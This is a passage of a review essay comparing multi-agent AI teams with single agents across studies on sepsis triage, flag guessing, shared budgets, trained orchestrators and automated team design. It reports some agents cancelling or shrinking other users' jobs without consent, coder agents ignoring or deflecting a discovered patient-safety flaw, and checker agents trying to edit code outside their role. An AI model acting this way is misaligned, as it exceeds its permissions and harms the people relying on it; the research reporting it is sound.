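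Cai and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks with equal budgets and put the scores on a common scale from 0 to 1. The schedule averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs. On the 11 tasks where they tested the parts separately, clearing the history alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, branching alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. This is better evidence than the 23 mathematics problems because it covers more kinds of task and holds the computation equal. It also favours a designed rule, since people fixed when the agent should start afresh, though not what it should try next. The method needs a reliable score for choosing among the copies, which many jobs lack.

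In a second set of experiments, called ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues had the same ten agents work either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 points, but which structure was better depended on the task. Management researchers have a similar idea about companies, called contingency theory, that no single form of organisation suits every kind of work. The finding counts against a developer writing one organisation chart and using it for every task. A model or person who could recognise the kind of task and choose a structure to suit it would do better than a fixed chart.

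### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Dividing a job can also leave part of it without an owner. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals that nobody could meet together. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the average cost should stay below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27. Even without a single false alarm, the average cost would be

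$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445 \text{ dollars}$$

The agents therefore had to decide how many cases to miss in order to save money. A missed case was fatal.

A manager agent split the program into eight modules, and eight coders, who could not contact each other, wrote one each. The team made a different choice from a single agent with the same model. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share the single agent's program caught. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. This pattern did not hold on a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views. There Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

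Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use when each bystander at an emergency leaves it to the others to help. Coders kept to their own modules and were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to find out that it missed patients. When they did find out, they more often left the problem alone, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. This failure is harder to train away because developers usually want an agent to keep to its assigned task.

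To test the explanation, they compared runs in which agents had behaved alike. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than the team. After adjusting for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The model that recorded these behaviours from the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

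They then added various structures to the team. In the sepsis task, averaged over the models, these produced the following gains:

| Added to the team | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Safety lead and safety document | +32 points |
| Safety lead | +26 points |
| Safety document | +15 points |
| Group chat | +13 points (not statistically significant) |

Appointing a safety lead helped this team. The manager made one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any file. It also helped when the manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document did not make agents test more or find more problems, so it probably helped by making each coder more cautious. Code reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling all eight coders that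 each was personally responsible, or requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

The original team already had a manager, so this was not a test of self-organised against designed teams. It does show a danger for both, because agents that divide the work themselves can also end up with eight modules and no one in charge of the result. All five models came from Anthropic, and other companies' models might behave differently.

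*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied four settings in which each agent served a different user. A named leader and clearly stated priorities also improved results in one of them, where the agents shared a budget. In another, where the agents placed a group food order, a more specific rule worked: no agent could order until it had read its messages.

### Whether a group is more than its members

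A group may do well simply because it has many agents, each acting as it would alone. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for evidence that groups can do more than this. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know the size of the group, and are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

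If the target is 80 and ten agents each guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all then raise their guesses to 12, the total is 120, which is too high. When agents all react in the same way, the total can keep swinging like this for a long time. The group does better if some agents keep their guesses while others adjust. Nobody assigns these roles, but groups of people can solve the game by adopting them on their own.

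Riedl's main measure is mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the amount that knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Sometimes two facts are informative only together. When switches at both ends of a corridor control one light, and either switch can change it, the position of one switch tells you nothing about whether the light is on, but the two positions together settle it. Information theorists call this synergy. One of Riedl's tests looks for it by calculating

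$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess was from an equal share of the target. A positive $S$ means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of the agents can explain. The measure is cautious in one way. If several agents carry the same information, the sum counts it several times, which can push $S$ below zero even when there is synergy.

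Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts, using GPT-4.1. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality and background, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Groups showed signs of synergy with all three prompts, but this evidence comes from pooling many weak results. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the test individually at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. Differences between agents were more stable with the second prompt than with the first, and most stable with the third. Only the third prompt produced behaviour clearly coordinated around the group's goal.

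The third prompt did not lead to significantly more wins, and all three prompts had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor agreement among agents predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets this as an illustration that coordination requires a balance between integration and differentiation. That is a reasonable reading of the correlation, but it gives developers no good reason to expect that adding the third prompt will improve results in this game. Riedl also found that each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. The study does not compare groups with a single agent, and it covers only one game, which Riedl chose because complementary roles are essential to it.

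### A few rules about the process

The studies agree more about the structure agents need than about how much freedom they should have. The successful arrangements set a few rules for how work proceeds, such as having agents act in a fixed order, having them explore separately before sharing ideas, or making one agent responsible for the whole. They leave open how to divide the problem and who should take each part. Such rules pass the test that a commenter on Brooks's essay proposed for built-in knowledge, because they prevent a common mistake and still allow almost any division of labour.

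Some mathematicians now tell agents how to search and leave the mathematics to them. *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026) includes a prompt for up to 64 agents that rules out fixed assignments, such as a set number of agents for each strategy. Instead, the lead agent must keep most of the others unaware of the favoured approach in early rounds, move some of them if too many converge on one idea, and share ideas only after separate agents have developed them.

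There is less evidence that freedom over roles itself helps. In the tests that come closest to isolating it, Dochkina found a small gain for one model and a larger loss for another, and Anthropic found little difference in its games. Strictly enforcing roles may not matter much for results either. *TeamBench* (2026) compared teams whose software permissions kept each agent to its role with teams that had only written instructions. Their success rates were statistically indistinguishable, but without the permissions, the agents assigned to check the code made 3.6 times as many attempts to edit it. A company might still want to enforce that boundary, because an agent that edits the code can no longer check it independently.

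The Bitter Lesson bears on whether better models will need fewer of these rules. In Anthropic's game experiment, newer models merged far more of their work than older ones, and the organisation specified in the prompt hardly mattered. In the sepsis task, the most capable model had the largest gap between team and single agent, and adding a safety lead and a safety document closed it.

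## Experiments comparing teams with a single agent

In the sepsis task, a single agent identified more patients on average than a team of nine agents using the same model. Researchers at Google and MIT tested how typical this is in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents, and a 2026 revision covered 260.

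### Five arrangements and six kinds of task

The researchers used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, usually with three workers:

- **Independent.** The agents work in parallel without contact, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator hands out work over several rounds, then checks and combines the results.
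- **Decentralised.** The agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator is in charge, but the workers can also message each other.

People designed all four, so the results concern teams in general and not self-organisation. The table gives average success rates over the models.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing company finances | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
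| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |

The study's two best-known figures, a gain of 81% and a loss of 70%, are relative changes. They correspond to a rise of 28 percentage points in finance and a fall of 40 points in Minecraft.

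A finance question about a merger splits easily. One agent can read the news and the regulators' statements, a second can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. A lone agent did all three in turn and covered each in less depth. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and finished. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents and spent its effort on messages about this three-step job, even though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

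Google's summary of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Google described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, but the revised paper explains that the figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused during a run. Teams can't have failed 17 times as often as single agents, because single agents already failed about half the tasks. The paper's average success rates imply that independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams about equally often. The independent teams also did not vote on their answers, so their poor results are not evidence against running several agents and taking the most common answer.

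### Where the 45% threshold comes from

The study's most quoted piece of advice is that a team stops paying once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The researchers did not find this by raising a model's ability step by step and watching for the point where teams began to lose. They fitted an equation with 20 coefficients to all 260 results. Two of its terms give the effect of adding agents, which is proportional to

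$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score on the task, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Single agents averaged about 46% over the six tasks, so the true conversion should come out slightly higher.

The more serious problem is that neither coefficient is well established. The 95% interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The p-value for the second rises from 0.004 to 0.105 once the researchers allow for similarity between results from the same benchmark. They still call the ceiling their most robust finding, because another coefficient remains significant after this correction. But that coefficient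 shows only that teams score higher on tasks where single agents score higher, which would be true with or without a threshold.

The rule did hold in 17 of 18 cases on the two benchmarks added in the revision. In those cases, the best team beat the single agent only where the single agent scored below 45%. The exception was GPT-5 on software faults, where the single agent scored 65% and the best team 70%. However, each score came from just 20 tasks, so chance alone produces some of this pattern. Teams would look helpful where the single agent happened to do badly on its 20 tasks, and harmful where it happened to do well.

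Results from stronger models only partly support the rule. On the web task, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 45%, 36% and 34% alone, and their best teams scored 48%, 50% and 48%. The Gemini models, which were weaker alone, gained more, as the rule predicts, but GPT-5.2 also gained slightly. The equation had correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases on familiar tasks, but here it predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models and was wrong each time. Gains well above the threshold have also been reported for some later trained teams and software projects.

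There is a good reason to expect some kind of threshold, though not the same one everywhere. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers a group in which each round of discussion corrects a share $u$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $d$ of the right ones. Accuracy then moves towards

$$p^* = \frac{u}{u+d}$$

If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong, $p^*$ is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy improve to 66% after one round, while agents that start at 85% fall to 81%. A model that abandons right answers less often has a lower $d$ and therefore a higher threshold. The 45% figure therefore applies to a few models from 2025 on six benchmarks, and a developer with a newer model has little reason to rely on it.

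### When a larger group becomes less accurate

The Google researchers tested at most nine agents. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), of NTT Research and Harvard, tested up to 128 in *Flag Game*. In their experiment, each agent sees only a random piece covering a sixteenth of a country's flag. The agents have to work out the country by telling each other what they think.

In the main test, the program repeatedly picked one agent to speak and another to listen. Each agent remembered at most eight messages. With GPT-4o, the share of agents that ended up naming the right country was highest in groups of 16 and then declined. The way groups failed also changed:

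| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

The ranges come from stricter and looser definitions of agreement. In one run with France's flag, 4 agents lacked the evidence to decide, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white stripes.

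Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the split to the evidence that agents happen to receive. Suppose that a random piece of evidence has a 20% chance of proving which country is right and a 3% chance of seeming to prove a wrong one. In a group of 4, there is a 41% chance that nobody has a decisive piece. In a group of 16, this falls to 3%, and there is still a 61% chance that nobody has a misleading piece. In a group of 128, some agents almost certainly have decisive pieces and others misleading ones. Those agents keep their answers, and the undecided agents continue to hear both the right answer and wrong ones.

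In the researchers' mathematical model, this explains why agents split into camps instead of agreeing on a wrong answer, but it doesn't by itself explain the fall in average accuracy. The model produced a peak in accuracy only when they used the evidence measured in each run, and that peak came at 32 agents instead of 16. Engelland (2026), who interviewed the researchers, gives another explanation in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*: agents in a large group mostly talk to those who already agree with them. The experiment paired speakers and listeners at random, so it can't support this explanation.

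In groups of eight, accuracy also depended on how agents communicated and who made the decision. Groups of GPT-4o did better than groups of the newer GPT-5.4 when agents talked in pairs, but worse when every agent saw every guess. In a third version, a manager who saw no part of the flag decided from the others' reports. With the same observers, managers running GPT-5.4 were right 57% of the time and those running GPT-4o about 48%. Instructions had a larger effect than any of these. When agents could see all the guesses, telling them to give more weight to other agents' views raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. In paired conversations, the strongest version of this advice worked less well than a milder one because it made agents copy mistaken speakers.

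Groups that mixed the two models beat uniform groups. A second model helps if it makes different mistakes at a similar rate, and these two were about equally accurate alone but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted the piece it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that the piece ruled out. Google's researchers had less success with mixed teams on their web task. Centralised teams that combined a strong and a weak model did 12.6 points worse on average than uniform teams of the stronger model, while mixed decentralised teams did 2 points better. Mixing probably helped less there because Google mostly combined models of unequal ability, and a weaker model mainly adds mistakes.

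NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026), a press release about an earlier version of the paper, turns the results into advice for companies, but Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions from those results about working swarms. A team of sixteen agents is best for guessing simple flags with GPT-4o. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while total token use kept rising as agents were added. These figures don't measure the quality of the websites.

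### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

Agents may also work separately because they serve different people. Paliskara and colleagues studied four settings of this kind, in which users' requests competed for something that could not satisfy everyone. Using models from 2026, they compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator that received every user's request.

In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens for their computing jobs. In the second, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic, so staff had to move routine appointments. The table shows results as a share of the best possible outcome when agents in the teams could message each other freely.

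| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, a group placed a food order or made a booking, and one member had a particular request. The coordinator met that request about twice as often as the team did.

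The causes differed. With the token budget, many agents in large groups never did anything; only 10% of Sonnet 5 agents acted in groups of sixteen, compared with 66% in groups of four. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, which Opus 5 agents never did. In the group orders, agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases it arrived too late to be read. In the clinic, even Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81% against 70%), because they could still read shared notes on each patient.

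Simple instructions reversed the result in the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team rose to 95% and the Sonnet 5 team to 92%, and both did much better than their coordinators. The coordinators did not receive these instructions and might have improved too, so this is weak evidence that a team is better. But the improvement does show that much of the team's disadvantage came from poor habits that a few sentences could correct. In the token-budget experiment, groups of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they were given a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first.

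In these experiments, the users wanted different things, and the coordinator had the advantage of knowing what all of them wanted. The experiments therefore don't test whether to divide one person's work among several agents. They matter for companies whose employees each bring their own agent, where nobody may have the authority to appoint a coordinator.

### How much of the gain is extra computation

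As in the code audit, a team's extra computation may explain its advantage over a single attempt. The studies differ in how well they rule this out:

| Study | Computation | Result for teams |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* | Roughly matched limits, but teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns | From a large gain to a large loss |
| Pavlova and Tanaka | Grew with the group, with no single agent given the same amount | Accuracy fell beyond 16 agents |
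| Paliskara and colleagues | No limit, and talking teams used more than all other arrangements combined | Loss in all four settings without extra rules |
| *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* | Equal allowance of thinking tokens | No gain at useful budgets |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Equal total tokens | Debate 1.5 points behind a vote on exam questions |

The teams that failed at Minecraft and at sharing a token budget had more turns or tokens than the single agent, so a lack of computation does not explain their failures. The 28-point gain in finance is less certain, because part of it may come from extra steps. Google's researchers say that they matched the total reasoning tokens, but their published settings allowed a single agent 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take 45 between them. A fair test would give one agent 45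 steps, or let several agents answer separately and vote.

Most of the benefit of using a team tends to disappear when researchers compare the team with a baseline that samples several answers or matches the team's budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine published studies. In 123 cases, a team beat a single attempt and the study also reported a baseline that sampled several answers. The team failed to beat that baseline in 53 of those cases. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, including cases where the team had lost to the single attempt, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. These figures come mostly from questions with short answers, which are easy to vote on, and they include weak team designs as well as good ones.

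*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* shows that the result depends on the token budget. With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debating teams averaged 37% and single agents 29%. With 500, single agents averaged 39% and debating teams 38%. Equal budgets also did not always lead to equal amounts of thinking. A single call to Gemini 2.5 stopped thinking well short of its limit, while a team's several calls together produced more visible thinking. A researcher who checked only the budget settings would have attributed any benefit of this extra thinking to the use of a team.

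The paper's theoretical argument uses the mutual information $I$ that Riedl used to look for synergy. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ is everything a single agent can see, and $M$ is the messages that agents write from it, then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Messages cannot add information about the answer, so an ideal single agent that uses everything in $C$ does at least as well as the team. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered text, so a single agent effectively works from a damaged copy of $C$. The inequality doesn't guarantee that this copy contains more information about the answer than a good set of messages, so a team could still do better on jobs with a lot of material.

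Some gains remain when budgets are equal, as in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* and Cai and colleagues' tests of repeated fresh starts. The fresh starts help without any conversation between agents, so they are stronger evidence for splitting up the computation than for teamwork.

### Which tasks suit a team

The best predictor in these experiments is whether agents can work on parts of a task separately. Google's researchers also gave each task a complexity score, but finance and Minecraft scored almost the same (0.41 and 0.42) and had opposite results. The score could not have been a fair predictor anyway, because the researchers based it partly on how teams had performed.

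A long chain of steps can sometimes be divided among agents. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million steps without an error by treating each step as a separate small job. This saves no time, since the critical path is as long as before, but no agent has to read the whole history. It works only if a short message can carry everything the next step needs. In Minecraft, the teams split a job that was already short, which added messages without any benefit.

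Teams also have more to gain when agents hold different information. If they all read the same material, discussion can improve how they use it but can't add to it. Agents with different information still have to share it and act on it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a question among several agents, their debate beat a cheaper vote but did worse than guessing at random among the four options. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5 agents in the clinic missed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case already had all the facts.

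The number of tools is a weaker guide. The Google study found that teams were two to six times less efficient than single agents on average over all its tasks, not specifically in work with many tools, as VentureBeat reported. The study's evidence that tools make this loss worse is no longer statistically significant after correction for similar results within a benchmark. On the office tasks, which had the most tools, decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents.

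A single agent's score is still useful because it shows how much room there is for improvement, and measuring it takes only one trial and little compute. A system that generates a new team for each job could run this trial first. But a low score is not enough reason to add agents. Single agents completed only 34% of the command-line tasks, well below the supposed threshold, and adding an orchestrator and three workers reduced that to 28%.

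## Systems that learn or generate their own organisation

In most of the experiments so far, either people wrote the team's structure or a model improvised it. Neither approach tests the Bitter Lesson directly, because the organisation did not come from a method that improves with more computation. Since 2024, researchers have tried to build such methods. Some use search to find a good team design, some train a model to manage other agents, and some have a team revise how it works after studying its past attempts.

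### Searching through team designs

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, started from Sutton's argument. Learned features had replaced hand-designed ones in image recognition, and they expected hand-designed agents to go the same way. They had a language model, the meta agent, write programs that run other agents. Its work follows a loop:

1. The archive starts with known designs, such as step-by-step reasoning, voting and debate.
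2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design and writes it as a short program. It then reviews the design twice to check that it is new.
3. The program attempts a set of validation questions. If it crashes, the meta agent can try up to five times to repair it.
4. The design and its score go into the archive, and the loop begins again.

A design can be almost any program, so the search could in principle reach any way of organising agents. In one run, GPT-4 wrote designs for 25 rounds and GPT-3.5 used them to solve small grid puzzles. The best design combined ideas about feedback from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well at first. This is why the archive keeps weak designs too. The discovered designs beat the hand-designed ones by about 14 points on a reading benchmark and a maths benchmark.

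*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) lists a dozen or so related systems, several of which use the same loop. Two of the best-known successors changed what the search covers:

| System | What it searches over | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' search (2024) | Any program the meta agent can write | One program for each kind of task |
| AFlow (2025) | Programs that combine a few ready-made operations | One program for each kind of task |
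| Agentic supernet (2025) | The probability of using each ready-made operation at each stage | A separate workflow for each question |

AFlow arranges its attempts in a tree, where each branch is an edited version of an earlier workflow. The search returns more often to branches that scored well, much as AlphaZero's did with promising moves. The supernet's controller picks operations one layer at a time and can stop early, so an easy question might need one model call and a hard one several agents.

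A narrower search wastes less computation on useless designs. But people chose the operations it can use, and most of them, such as voting and self-criticism, were already well known. The search can only rearrange these human discoveries, whereas Sutton advised against building such discoveries into AI systems.

### Training an orchestrator

Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward, to train its Kimi K2.5 model to divide up work. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that can use tools itself or create subagents and give them tasks. Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports like any other outside information.

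Moonshot froze the subagents because it is hard to tell which subagents deserve credit for a result. A team can reach the right answer even if one subagent did poor work, and can fail even if most did well. Training all of them on the final result would therefore reward some bad work and punish some good work. But because they are frozen, the subagents never learn to work better as a team.

The reward has three parts:

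$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term rewards a good final result. The first rewards creating subagents, because an orchestrator that starts out bad at delegating might otherwise settle into doing everything itself. On its own, this reward would encourage the orchestrator to start many subagents with pointless tasks, so the second term rewards it for subtasks that its subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end only the final result counted.

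Moonshot also limited the length of each attempt by its critical path. In stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps and subagent $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$. The limit applies to

$$\sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 steps, although the agents took 53 in total. If the orchestrator splits the longest job into three jobs of 10 steps, the stage counts as 13. An extra subagent therefore adds nothing to the count unless it is the slowest. This suits a user in a hurry but gives the orchestrator little reason to save tokens.

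Moonshot chose training tasks that favoured working in parallel, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. A single agent would struggle to finish these tasks within the step limit. The model learned when and how to delegate without being told to work in parallel.

| Test | One agent | One agent that clears its context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
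| WideSearch (collecting many items from the web) | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large parallel jobs | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

Moonshot highlights the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp, but a single agent gets 14.3 of those points by discarding its old history when its context fills up, so the swarm adds 3.5. The gain in speed is more convincing. On WideSearch, the swarm reached the lowest target score in a third of the single agent's time and the highest in less than a quarter. All these comparisons are with single agents, so they do not show whether the trained orchestrator is better than one that follows hand-written instructions.

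Moonshot's next version, released in April 2026, raised the limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 and 4,000, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*. Verdent, a software vendor, reports that the swarm's BrowseComp score rose from 78.4 to 86.3. The Decoder reports 83.2 for K2.6 without mentioning a swarm. If that is a single agent's score, the swarm's lead was still only about 3 points, and most of the improvement came from the model. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports 91.2 for the later Kimi K3 but does not specify whether it used a swarm.

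Verdent also points out that developers can neither inspect nor adjust the rule K2.6 uses to reassign work when a subagent stalls. In a hand-written harness, the developer would set a time limit and could change it.

### Learning how to hold a discussion

Some trained orchestrators, such as Conductor (2026), write new instructions for the workers on every problem. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) instead had teams learn general methods of working, then froze those methods. Their maths team (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3) learned from 15 problems from the AIME, a US school mathematics contest. Their knowledge team (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1) learned from 25 graduate-level science questions. They chose older models because newer ones already answer most of the test questions correctly.

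The teams learn written strategies without changing any model's weights. Each strategy lays out the phases of a discussion and, for each phase, who takes part, how many rounds there are, what instructions the participants get, and what the other members see afterwards. It does not specify how to divide a particular problem.

The first strategy is an ordinary debate that ends in a vote. One member then reads the transcripts to find what went wrong and proposes changes. It can make three proposals per training problem in each of six rounds, or up to 270 in total for the maths team. If a proposal solves the problem it came from, the team tries it on five others. A separate copy of the model rejects strategies that contain answers or facts from the training problems. At the end, an automatic procedure keeps ten strategies that solve different problems.

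One of the maths strategies was a response to DeepSeek's solutions, which sometimes covered cases the other models had missed but also contained errors. Under this strategy, DeepSeek presents its work and then sits out the next phase while the other two models check the disputed steps. The team learned this strategy from experience, in line with the Bitter Lesson, but it might be useless if another model replaced DeepSeek.

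In one contest problem, the answer was the number of divisors of a large number. To count them, one factors the number into primes, adds 1 to each exponent and multiplies the results. All three models first gave wrong answers. In the discussion, o3-mini worked out that the exponents of 2, 3 and 5 were 4, 3 and 2 and that every other prime factor had an exponent of 1, but it counted only five of these. DeepSeek pointed out that there are six, which gives $5 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2^6 = 3840$, and Claude checked the other exponents.

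On a new problem, the team runs all ten strategies, and one member picks the best-supported answer. The table gives average scores over five maths and physics benchmarks and three knowledge and logic benchmarks.

| Method | Maths and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| The debate that learning started from | 54.1% | 69.6% |
| Vote over ten answers from one model | 55.4% | 67.5% |
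| Learned strategies, three copies of one model | 56.0% | 70.9% |
| One model plays every role, at about the team's total computation | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% | 79.6% |
| Learned strategies, three different models | 66.7% | 72.8% |

The maths team clearly beat a single model that used about the same computation, while the knowledge team was only 0.7 points ahead. By contrast, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that self-organising teams without such learning performed worse than their best member, unlike human teams.

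Pappu and colleagues rely most on the comparison with a perfect choice among the members' answers. A team that only picked the best of those answers could never score above 59.0%, so the discussions must have produced some correct answers that no member had given. With more attempts, the members might also have found those answers alone. The perfect choice uses one answer from each model, while the team's ten strategies involve 68 turns of discussion per problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A stricter test would compare the team with a perfect choice among many separate answers from all three models. The samples are also small. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the team's lead of 13.4 points over the perfect choice on the 2026 contest is about four problems.

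The large gain appeared only when different models used the learned strategies. With three copies of o3-mini, the strategies scored 56.0%, compared with 55.4% for a simple vote. A hand-designed method that combined the three different models' answers without the learned strategies reached 57.3%, although it did not use the same amount of computation.

### Recognising a correct answer

The knowledge team's ten strategies produced at least one correct answer for 87.9% of questions, but the final choice was correct for only 72.8%. For the maths team, the figures were 75.2% and 66.7%. Both teams lost accuracy when a correct answer was available but not recognised.

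Psychologists who study groups use the term "demonstrability" for how easy it is to tell right reasoning from wrong. Pappu and colleagues measured it by using ten outside models as judges, showing them one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem and counting how often they preferred the correct one. Across eight benchmarks, the team's lead over its best member tended to grow with the judges' accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On the 2026 AIME, the judges chose correctly 69% of the time and the team gained 29 points. On physics questions, they chose correctly 42% of the time, worse than guessing, and the team gained 6 points.

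One AIME problem shows how this can work within a discussion. Two members had included some cases in which a sequence counts downwards. Claude pointed out that one of these cases would require a term in position −19, which cannot exist. Anyone can check that without solving the problem, and both members changed their answers. A vote would have chosen the wrong answer by two to one. When agents disagree about a fact in chemistry, there may be no such check, and the group can settle on a confident mistake. In one chemistry question, the only member with the right answer was persuaded to abandon it during an ordinary debate.

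The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. On six of the eight benchmarks, the judges chose correctly between 52% and 56% of the time, so small differences determine much of the ranking. The judges were also mostly small or old models, and the ranking might differ with stronger ones. Nobody has yet kept the problems the same, made their solutions easier to check, and measured whether the team then gains more.

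### Generated teams against repeated sampling

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) compared six systems that generate teams automatically, including Hu and colleagues' search, AFlow and the supernet, with a simple vote over five answers from one model. Some of the researchers had helped build two of the six, so they had no obvious reason to want the systems to fail.

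The table gives accuracy with GPT-5 and, in brackets, the total cost of each test, including the search for a design. MAS-Orchestra is an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning.

| Method | Science questions | Hard maths | Software faults | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over five answers | 87% ($46) | 34% ($116) | 57% ($286) | 84% ($67) |
| Hu and colleagues' search | 85% ($832) | 35% ($847) | 27% ($125) | 68% ($650) |
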